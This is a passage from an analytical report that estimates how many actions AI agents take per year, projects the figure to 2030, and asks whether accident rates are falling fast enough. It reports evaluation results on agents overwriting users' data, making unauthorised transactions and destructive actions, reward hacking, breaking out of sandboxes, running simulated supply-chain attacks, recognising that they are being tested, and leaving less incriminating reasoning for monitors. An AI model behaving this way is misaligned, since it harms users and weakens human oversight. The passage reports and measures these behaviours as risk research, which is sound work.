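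Google publishes the most regular figures on token use. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 16.8 quadrillion a year (a quadrillion is a million billion). Across all its products, including Search, Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or over 38 quadrillion a year, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

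The investment research site I/O Fund estimates the world total at about 370 trillion tokens a day, or 135 quadrillion a year, with a floor of 300 trillion a day. This outside estimate deserves less trust than Google's own figures, but it is compatible with them, since it would give Google a little over a quarter of the total.

Agents use only some of these tokens. Much of Google's total goes to summaries in Search and answers in its chat app, which involve few or no tool calls. In the first half of 2026, Google's API processed 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the company's total. If agents used half of the API's tokens, they would account for about an eighth of the total. Agents' share is probably much higher at Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and is best known for its coding agent. A reasonable assumption is that agents use 30% of tokens worldwide, with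 a range of 10% to 60%.

Tokens per action is also an assumption, though the way agents work narrows it down. Each time an agent acts, the model rereads the run's history, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands. Suppose a run starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each action adds 1,500. The model then reads 15,000 tokens for the first action and 73,500 for the fortieth, an average of about 44,000 over the run. The model's output adds little. Claude Code writes about 2,400 words for every ten actions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which is roughly 320 tokens per action.

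Using 45,000 tokens per action, the calculation is:

135 quadrillion × 0.3 ÷ 45,000 = 900 billion actions a year

The low estimate is 73 billion actions a year, assuming the floor of 300 trillion tokens a day, a 10% share and 150,000 tokens per action. The high estimate is 8.1 trillion, assuming 370 trillion tokens a day, a 60% share and 10,000 tokens per action.

The largest hidden uncertainty is whether the published totals include tokens that the model has read before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes how servers keep the results of earlier processing in a store called the KV cache and reuse them at each step instead of processing the whole history again. If the totals left out the reused tokens, each action would account for only about 2,000 tokens, and the same calculation would give 20 trillion actions, which is hard to reconcile with the number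 of people who use agents.

Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in actions. When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, the AI news site The Decoder argued that the figure mostly reflected computing effort and that token consumption was growing faster than use. A model that reasons for longer before each command uses more tokens without taking more actions.

### Estimating from users

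The second calculation starts from the people who use agents:

N = weekly users × hours a week × actions an hour × 52

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June. By mid-July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, had 8 million combined, according to Dong (董) in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google's agent platform, Antigravity, had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The OpenAI and Google figures add up to 10.4 million, although some people use agents from both companies. With Claude Code and smaller products included, a reasonable guess is 15 million weekly users, with a range of 10 to 30 million.

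The best evidence on how people use coding agents is Anthropic's study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user wrote a prompt and Claude took about 10 actions on average, though sometimes more than 100. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. It took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and about 5 for novices.

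Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The millions who joined Codex and ChatGPT Work in one week of July probably use agents less, so 10 hours is a safer assumption, with a range of 5 to 20. The study doesn't give actions per hour. If users send a prompt every six minutes, because they also have to read the results and decide what to do next, an hour contains ten prompts and 100 actions. A plausible range is 50 to 300. The ceiling is about 800, since Anthropic found that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and an agent that never waited for its user could fit 80 such turns into an hour. The central calculation is:

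15 million × 10 × 100 × 52 = 780 billion actions a year

The input ranges give a low estimate of 130 billion actions and a high estimate of 9.4 trillion. These estimates leave out agents that run unattended, either on a schedule or inside other software. Anthropic excluded such use from its study and calls it a substantial share of activity. If it equaled the activity counted here, the central estimate would double to about 1.6 trillion.

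In this calculation, agents take an average of 52,000 actions a year per user. At that rate, the company in the first section's invented example, whose agents take 200 million actions a year, would have about 3,850 people using agents.

At four turns per session and ten actions per turn, a session has about 40 actions, fewer than the 100 assumed earlier to convert the rate of severe monitor evasion to a per-action rate. With 40 actions per session, that rate would be one attempt per 2,100 actions, although the two studies cover different sessions.

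### Estimating from spending

Money gives a third estimate:

N = yearly revenue from agent use ÷ revenue per action

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's commentary *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

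Neither figure separates agents from chat. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per token. Much of this revenue probably comes from agents. OpenAI earns more from subscriptions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, many of whom mainly chat. If agents account for half of the two companies' combined revenue, they bring in $59 billion. The range for that share is a quarter to three quarters.

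At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, an action that uses 45,000 tokens costs 4.5 cents. The average is low because most of the tokens are ones the model has already read, and providers charge less for those. Rounding up to 5 cents gives:

$59 billion ÷ $0.05 = 1.2 trillion actions a year

A range of 1 to 20 cents per action, combined with the range for agents' share, gives anything from 150 billion to 8.9 trillion.

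Revenue leaves out Google, companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, and the AI companies' own use of agents. Subscriptions also weaken the link between revenue and actions, because one subscriber may run an agent all day while another hardly uses it for the same fixed monthly fee.

A rough estimate using the same price suggests that non-coding staff use agents little so far. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business customers' employees who use Claude for work other than coding cost an average of less than $75 a month. Even if agents accounted for all of that, it would buy fewer than 1,500 actions a month at 5 cents each, compared with about 4,300 for the average user in the previous calculation.

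### Comparing the three estimates

| Route | Low | Central | High | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 73 billion | 900 billion | 8.1 trillion | Agents' share of tokens and tokens per action |
| Users | 130 billion | 780 billion | 9.4 trillion | Actions per hour; leaves out unattended agents |
| Spending | 150 billion | 1.2 trillion | 8.9 trillion | Cost per action |

*Actions per year at the rates of the second half of 2026. All figures are calculations from the inputs above, not measurements.*

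The central estimates agree more closely than their inputs justify. Assuming 20,000 tokens per action instead of 45,000 would give 2 trillion actions by the token route. The spending route also depends on the number of tokens per action, because that number affects the cost of each action, so an error in it would skew both estimates in the same direction. The user route doesn't depend on tokens, which makes it the most useful check on the others.

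Each low or high estimate assumes that every input takes its least or most favourable value at once, which is unlikely, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle of a range than at either end. A fair summary forecast is 1 trillion actions, with a range of 100 billion to 10 trillion. The estimate based on users probably gives the most reliable minimum, because it covers only people at a keyboard and still exceeds 100 billion.

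### How fast use is growing

The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 range from a doubling every month to no growth at all.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens through Google's API (Rijo) | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 7 billion to nearly 32 billion a minute, about 4.6 times |
| Weekly users of Codex, including ChatGPT Work by July (Dong) | February to mid-July 2026 | Under 1 million to 8 million, more than 8 times |
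| Claude Code users (Anthropic) | January to mid-February 2026 | 2 times |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue (The Straits Times) | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 3 times |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (Freedom Bunker) | End of September to end of November 2026 | None |

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than any yearly figure in the table. It reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times the amount for the same months of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Enterprise spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents.

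The fastest growth is inside the AI companies. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI). A year of this would multiply use by 4,096, so it cannot last long. The number of researchers cannot have doubled every month, so use per researcher must have grown a lot, through more runs, longer runs or more expensive models.

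Growth over short periods like these can mislead. Part of the July jump in Codex's user numbers came from adding a new product to the count. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn after a burst of sales in September, but the number of actions agents took may still have grown. If prices fall by half and revenue stays the same, customers are buying twice as many tokens.

### Projecting to 2030

The number of actions in 2030 depends on how many people use agents, how many runs each of them starts, and how many actions each run contains:

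N = adopters × runs per adopter × actions per run

Here the runs include those that schedules or other agents start on someone's behalf.

The number of adopters has grown fastest but has the clearest ceiling. A fivefold increase from 15 million would mean 75 million weekly agent users, fewer than the number of people who already pay for ChatGPT. The number of runs per adopter could grow much further, since one person can start many runs at once and companies can start runs without anyone asking for them. OpenAI's researchers are the best example of this growth so far.

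In typical use, the number of actions per run is probably growing more slowly than agents' time horizons, which have doubled every few months. Time horizons measure what agents can do, which is more than most users ask of them. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, but the longest turns grew. The length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is an imperfect guide to the number of actions, because faster models can fit more actions into the same time.

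The next table starts from 1 trillion actions in 2026. The multiples are judgements informed by the evidence above, and the results are calculations.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| Runs per adopter | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| Actions per run | 1.25 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Combined growth | 5 times | 30 times | 300 times |
| Actions in 2030 | 5 trillion | 30 trillion | 300 trillion |
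| Average growth per year | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |
| Tokens needed at 45,000 per action | 225 quadrillion | 1,350 quadrillion | 13,500 quadrillion |

The high case is close to what would happen if use of Google's API kept growing at the past year's rate of 4.6 times a year, which would multiply the total by nearly 450 in four years. The central case assumes that growth averages about half that rate. The 2030 figures are proportional to the starting figure, so if agents took 3 trillion actions in 2026 instead of 1 trillion, every figure for 2030 would be three times higher.

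### Limits on growth

Agents can take only as many actions as data centres can serve. Goldman Sachs forecast in May 2026 that the world would process 47 quadrillion tokens a month in 2028, according to I/O Fund. That is about 565 quadrillion a year, roughly four times the current rate. If the total grew by the same factor again by 2030, it would reach about 2,400 quadrillion. The central case would use 57% of that, compared with the 30% assumed for agents today. The high case would use more than five times the whole supply, so it could happen only if agents used far fewer tokens per action, fewer than 5,000 even if they had 60% of the supply.

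Forecasts of token use have been far too low before. The computer maker Dell predicted 57 quadrillion tokens a year for 2028, and I/O Fund puts the current rate at 2.4 times that. Data centre capacity gives a more reliable upper limit over a year or two, because companies can use only the data centres they have already started building.

Shortages of computing capacity already affect how agents work. Pichai told investors in July that Google remained short of capacity even as its API traffic reached 22 billion tokens a minute. After its users surged the same month, OpenAI cut the longest history that Codex could read from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, though partly because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges. With shorter histories, each action uses fewer tokens, so the same computers can serve more actions. But agents also have to summarise their history sooner, and the summary can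 leave out limits on what they are allowed to do.

Epoch AI expects the leading AI companies to face a tighter limit on their growth once they use most of the world's AI computing power. So far, they have been able to grow by taking a larger share of it, but at that point their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers make chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production from there would require dramatic economic changes.

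**Power.** Data centres also need electricity, and OpenAI measures its computing capacity by how much power it uses. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the energy used per action stayed the same, serving 30 times as many actions would require the whole industry to grow at that pace for about three more years. Google claims up to twice the performance per watt for its newest chips, which would halve the extra power needed if all the chips in use improved as much. Agents that reason for longer before each action would need more power.

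At 5 cents an action, the central case would cost customers $1.5 trillion a year, about 13 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn from all their products. At 1 cent, they would pay $300 billion. Reaching 1 cent would require prices to fall by about a third every year for four years, and recent changes have been at least that large. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported by Rijo, a task costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. OpenAI priced one of its October models, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of two others in its range.

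A lower cost per task doesn't always mean more actions. Suppose a new model finishes a task in 24 actions where the old one needed 40. At the same price per action, each task would cost 40% less, but the same amount of work would also take 40% fewer actions. N would grow only if the savings led the customer to delegate over two thirds more tasks.

AI companies' commitments to buy computing power favour growth in the number of actions, N. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030, according to Mint. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has to pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. A company in that position has a strong incentive to cut prices when demand is weak rather than leave its computers idle. Lower prices would reduce revenue per action but probably increase the number of actions. Weak demand might therefore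 slow growth in N less than growth in revenue, unless the company can no longer pay for the capacity.

Capacity and price together make the high case unlikely without large efficiency gains. Slow adoption outside software could lead to the low case even if capacity were plentiful. A range of 5 to 100 trillion actions in 2030 covers the cases that fit current evidence on supply, and 300 trillion is a useful stress test.

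### Forecasts of the number of agents

Consultancies and software vendors often forecast the growth of the agent market, but these forecasts can't replace an estimate of N because they are in dollars. The research firm IDC, for example, estimates that AI of all kinds will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Mint reports that Anthropic cites this figure in its filing and thinks it is probably too low, though Anthropic has an interest in a large estimate because it is selling shares. Trout and colleagues cite analysts who expect agents to produce hundreds of billions of dollars of value by 2030, but this forecast doesn't include the number of actions agents will take.

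Even with a good forecast of the number of agents, estimating their total actions requires an estimate of how many actions each one takes. Suppose there are 1 billion agents in 2030. If each takes 10 actions a day, the total is about 3.7 trillion actions a year. If each takes 1,000, the total is 365 trillion. An agent that answers a few customers' questions a week and one that tests software all night each count as one agent, although the second may take thousands of times as many actions.

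The word "agent" is also ambiguous. It could mean a set of instructions that someone saved and never used again, a program that runs continuously, or one of twenty temporary helpers that a coding agent starts for a single task. Vendors also report figures that don't count agents. Pichai cited nearly 70 million total downloads of Google's kit for building agents, but one developer can download it many times without ever deploying an agent. A forecast of agent numbers is usable only with a definition of "agent" and an estimate of how many actions each one takes.

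### Why the mix matters as much as the total

The same N can lead to very different losses, because the other factors depend on what the agents are doing. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample from its API. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each account for no more than a few percent. The sample excludes Claude Code, and other products such as Codex are also mainly for coding, so software's share of all agent actions is probably higher than half.

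Coding has unusually good protection against mistakes. People can run tests, compare versions and review changes before release, and they can often restore an earlier version afterwards. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. People would then catch fewer bad actions in time, so b would be higher. This difficulty could also slow adoption in those fields, since people are less willing to delegate work they cannot easily check.

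Agents' move into new fields also changes q, the chance that an incident becomes a large loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents take 1 trillion actions a year, that the hazard is 1 in 10 million in every field, and that 1 in 100,000 software incidents and 1 in 1,000 finance incidents cost more than $1 million. The table leaves out other fields, whose share stays the same.

| | Actions | Incidents | Serious incidents |
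|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% of actions | 500 billion | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Finance, 3% of actions | 30 billion | 3,000 | 3 |
| Software, after falling to 38% | 380 billion | 38,000 | 0.4 |
| Finance, after growing to 15% | 150 billion | 15,000 | 15 |

The number of serious incidents rises from 3.5 to 15.4, although N and the hazard stay the same. A forecaster who used the original average for q would miss more than three quarters of the incidents.

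Agents are already spreading beyond software work. OpenAI is aiming GPT-6.1 Terra at high-volume work such as invoice processing and data entry, and now sells a version of ChatGPT Work for investment banking and equity research, PYMNTS reports. Google is adding agents to Search that will make bookings and purchases, according to Rijo. Among Claude Code users outside software, the fastest-growing groups are in management, sales and law.

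The work done in coding tools is also changing. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026 the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it and running pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The growth in operating software is probably the more dangerous of the two increases because that work often involves live systems, where a wrong command can take effect immediately. A forecast that treats all coding sessions alike would miss this shift.

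If software's share of actions fell from 50% to 30% by 2030, the central projection would give 9 trillion software actions and 21 trillion in other fields. Software actions would grow 18-fold and the rest 42-fold, compared with 30-fold for the total. If other fields account for only 30% of actions today, their actions would grow 70-fold to reach the same 21 trillion. These fields also have the fewest measurements of a, b and q.

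Health care and physical work deserve separate estimates even while their share of agent actions is small. Anthropic asked Claude to score the actions in its API sample for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) were among the groups with the highest average scores. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6. Some of these actions may have been simulations, but a real mistake with reactive chemicals could cause a serious injury, and an incident that does so counts as serious regardless of its financial cost.

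The share of actions that are hard to undo matters in every field. If 0.8% are irreversible, as in the API sample, 1 trillion actions a year in 2026 include 8 billion irreversible ones, most of them harmless, and the central case for 2030 includes 240 billion. The share could also rise if agents handle more payments, bookings and messages to customers, which are harder to reverse than changes to code. If it doubled to 1.6%, agents would take 480 billion irreversible actions in 2030, 60 times as many as in 2026, although total actions would have grown only 30-fold.

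## Whether rates fall faster than use grows

If agents take 30 times as many actions in 2030 as in 2026, accidents will become more frequent unless the average action becomes at least 30 times less likely to cause one. Some measured rates have fallen fast enough to offset that growth, but others have barely changed. On one UK government test, OpenAI's newest large model did much worse than its predecessor.

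### The break-even condition

From one year to the next, the expected number of incidents above a given size is multiplied by:

growth in N × change in a × change in b × change in q(x)

Each term is next year's value divided by this year's. Incidents become more frequent if the product is above 1 and less frequent if it is below 1. The product for incidents of any size leaves out q.

The invented company expects 0.2 serious incidents a year. Suppose that next year its agents take 2.3 times as many actions, a falls by 30%, b stays the same, and q($1 million) rises by 10% because the agents handle larger accounts. The expected count is then multiplied by 2.3 × 0.7 × 1 × 1.1 = 1.77, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.35 even though each action is 30% less likely to be a destructive attempt.

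If N grows by a factor of G each year, a × b × q must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/G each year to keep the number of incidents constant.

| Growth in actions | Factor per year | Yearly fall needed | Total fall needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low projection | 1.5 | 33% | 80% |
| Central projection | 2.3 | 57% | 97% |
| High projection | 4.2 | 76% | 99.7% |

If use grows at the central rate, the product of the three factors has to halve every ten months to offset that growth. No single factor has to fall that fast. If a and b each fell by 34% a year, their product would fall by 57% a year, which is about the same as halving every ten months.

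A one-off improvement offsets rising use only temporarily. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, replacing human approval with a classifier cut the pass-through rate nearly eightfold. Under the central growth estimate, an improvement of that size would offset about two and a half years of extra actions.

Rates also need to fall faster for some kinds of work than for others. If software actions grow 18-fold by 2030 and all other actions 42-fold, as in the earlier projection, rates need to fall 51% a year for software and 61% a year for other work to offset the growth.

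### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the trend. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile, so they built one index of incidents and one of use, covering 2023 to 2025. Each index is the average of its data series, each scaled to equal 1 in 2023.

The incident index combines four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI (173 filed in the three years), and one series each for OpenAI and Anthropic, based on measures such as content removals, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The use index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access, with double weight on spending.

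By 2025, use had reached 19.26 times its 2023 level and incidents 3.77 times, which means they grew by roughly 350% and 100% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level, a drop of about 56% a year. That is almost exactly the fall needed to offset growth in N at the central rate, but use grew faster than the central rate in those years, so incidents nearly quadrupled.

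Trout and colleagues checked the result by recalculating the ratio with one or two of the nine series left out. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception leaves out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own counts remain. They attribute it partly to missing 2023 data. The 45 versions are not independent tests, because they all reuse the same nine series, and leaving series out cannot correct an error that the remaining ones share.

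Unreported incidents could cause such an error. Trout and colleagues suspect that the incident database misses a growing share of events as AI failures become routine news, and that companies don't disclose their own failures. If the share of incidents captured by the index halved between 2023 and 2025, the true ratio would have fallen to 39% of its 2023 level, a drop of 37% a year. Incidents would then rise by about 45% a year if use grew at the central rate. The bias could also run in the other direction, since companies that invest more in detecting abuse report more of it.

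The researchers add that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend, that the incident index mixes very different signals, and that most of the use is by consumers. The mix of signals is the largest problem for accident forecasts, because banned accounts and reports of abuse material mostly reflect people misusing AI, and lawsuits include copyright disputes. None of the series isolates unintended damage by agents, and the use index doesn't count actions.

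The results differ widely depending on which series are compared. Over two years, reports in the incident database roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of reports to spending fell by more than 90%. But much of that spending has little to do with the consumer products that most of the reports involve. The only comparison within a single company is between OpenAI's moderation actions and ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025. The actions grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

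Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more costly as people use AI for more consequential work. They support this with individual court cases, which are not enough to estimate how fast q is rising. If h fell by 56% each year while actions grew 2.3 times, the number of incidents would stay about level, but if q($1 million) also rose by 20% a year, serious incidents would grow by about 22% a year.

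### Reliability since 2024

Controlled tests avoid the reporting problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

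The researchers scored each model on twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 on that task. One that succeeds in four out of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

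The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months, while the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Results still varied from run to run, and many models still did worse when the same request was reworded.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because the average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that a run breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, with low, medium and high severity counting as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that broke a rule in 10% of runs, with an average severity of 0.5, would score 0.95. Recent models did improve on safety, breaking rules markedly less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company complied best.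 The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The rate of rule-breaking is much closer to a than the overall score is, so the slow progress in reliability doesn't show that a has stopped falling. But the safety results are limited, because a model judged the violations and each tested model had only 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each). Even a model with no violations in 130 runs could have a violation rate of 2.3%, far above the rates that matter for serious accidents.

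### Why longer time horizons do not settle the question

METR's time horizons have grown roughly sevenfold a year since 2023. If failures arrive at a constant rate per minute of human work, a horizon seven times as long means a failure rate one seventh as high. If the share of actions that are destructive fell at the same pace, incidents would fall by about two thirds a year at the central estimate of growth in use, but if that share stayed the same, they would more than double. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how closely the rate of destructive actions tracks the rate of ordinary failures.

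The horizon and a, the rate of destructive actions, need not change together. Suppose that 1 action in 100 ends a run through an ordinary failure, such as repeating the same steps, and 1 in 100,000 is destructive. Halving the ordinary failures would double the horizon but leave a unchanged.

The file-overwriting test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that a task score can stay the same while a harmful error becomes more common. The test plants a user's own changes and data where the agent is working and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.5 did so in 12% of cases and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17%, an increase of about 40%. Yet each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of cases.

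Some of the increase may come from a change in instructions. OpenAI previously gave its models extra prompts urging caution, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. But in separate tests of coding agents, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

Other comparisons give similar results. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests models together with the software that runs them as agents. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but did worse on safety. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracks reward hacking, in which an agent passes a test by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the work. Violations generally rose from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. According to the paper, the rates depend on how many flaws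 each test has.

Agents that do well in a tidy environment can also do much worse in a messy one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* compares plain tasks with versions that add several hazards to the agent's surroundings. The pass rate of the five models that did best on the plain tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, while that of the five weakest fell by 24.5 percentage points. The strongest models started with higher scores, so they had more room to drop, and these figures measure failed tasks rather than destructive actions. Still, success on plain tasks is a poor guide to behaviour in a company's real systems.

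Greater ability can even raise b. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against 1, so a barrier that contained an older model may not contain a newer one. If a new model made half as many destructive attempts but got 3 in 100 of them past the barriers, compared with 1 in 100 for the old model, the hazard would rise by half.

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that capability and safety are only partly correlated, but that training aimed at safety reduces unsafe behaviour more than general gains in ability would. Whether a falls therefore depends on whether developers keep working on safety.

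### Destructive actions from one model to the next

Developers seem to be working on reducing failure rates. The failure rate on Anthropic's destructive production test fell about 31-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. Overwriting increased with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but in September the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reported large improvements on almost every alignment test.

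One set of tests puts agents in simulated workplace applications where instructions are ambiguous and permissions are confusing, but there is always a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. Even if Astra took no destructive actions in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on its true rate would still be 0.3%.

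OpenAI repeated these tests with its products' usual policy on when the model should ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's overall rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Without the policy, switching from Sol to Astra reduces the rate 5.5-fold, and adding the policy to Sol reduces it 2.4-fold. Multiplying these predicts a 13-fold reduction from making both changes, but the actual reduction is 6.3-fold because the better model and the policy prevent many of the same mistakes. A forecaster who multiplies separate trends for models and safeguards can easily count some of the improvement twice.

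The replay of past work gives a better estimate for ordinary coding. OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and had a monitor label the responses. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's at severity 3 or above, which covers behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's count was 53% lower, with a range of about 30% to 69% from chance alone if the flags were independent.

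The estimated fall assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching both models. It relied on their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 50% of Astra's (invented figures), the true counts would be 91 and 68, a fall of 25%. The problem is probably smaller for obvious destruction, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise from the actions alone. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, the fall was about 57%.

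The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite on a different kind of task. Its test simulates a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other models simulate every response, so the agent can't harm anyone. In September 2026, AISI concluded that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, such as trying to slip malicious code into an outside project, more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

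Those rates count completed attacks, so a more skilled model would have a higher rate even if it tried no more often. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. The system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. That 30-fold difference is larger than any gap between the two models in the table.

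| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, any unwanted outcome (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% | Down 82% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 3.0% | Down 63% |
| Replayed coding tasks, serious flags (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% | Down 53% |
| Simulated supply-chain attacks (The Next Web, reporting AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% | Up 4.6 times |

A single trend in *a* can't describe these results. The replay is the best guide to everyday coding because its tasks are a sample of real work. AISI's test is more relevant to agents that face very hard tasks with an open internet connection. The 53% fall between two releases less than two months apart can't be converted into a yearly rate, because the earlier release had made some behaviour worse.

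### The comparison with airlines

Airline accident rates have fallen for decades while traffic has grown many times over, so growth in use doesn't have to mean more accidents. But airlines had much more time to reduce their rates. If flights increase by 5% a year, the accident rate has to fall by just under 5% a year, or by half in about 14 years, to keep the number of accidents constant. At the central growth rate for agents, their accident rate has to halve in ten months.

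Aviation's way of learning from accidents also suits technology that changes slowly. Investigators find the cause of a crash, and the remedy stays useful because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. AI developers replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in new ways. They do have the advantage that one update can correct a fault for every user at once.

Agents that matched aviation's safety standards would still have a sizeable number of accidents. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as the regulator defines "catastrophic". At 100 actions an hour, the pace assumed earlier for people using coding agents, the current 1 trillion actions a year would take 10 billion hours. Agents that met the same hourly target would make 10 such errors a year now and 300 a year at the central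 projection for 2030.

### What to assume about improvement

The next table shows the ratio of incidents in 2030 to incidents in 2026 for several yearly rates of decline in the hazard, with q held constant.

| Yearly fall in the hazard | Low growth (5 times) | Central growth (30 times) | High growth (300 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 | 300 |
| 12% (OpenAI's moderation actions per message) | 2.9 | 18 | 176 |
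| 40% (a judgement) | 0.6 | 3.9 | 39 |
| 56% (the index of Trout and colleagues) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 11 |

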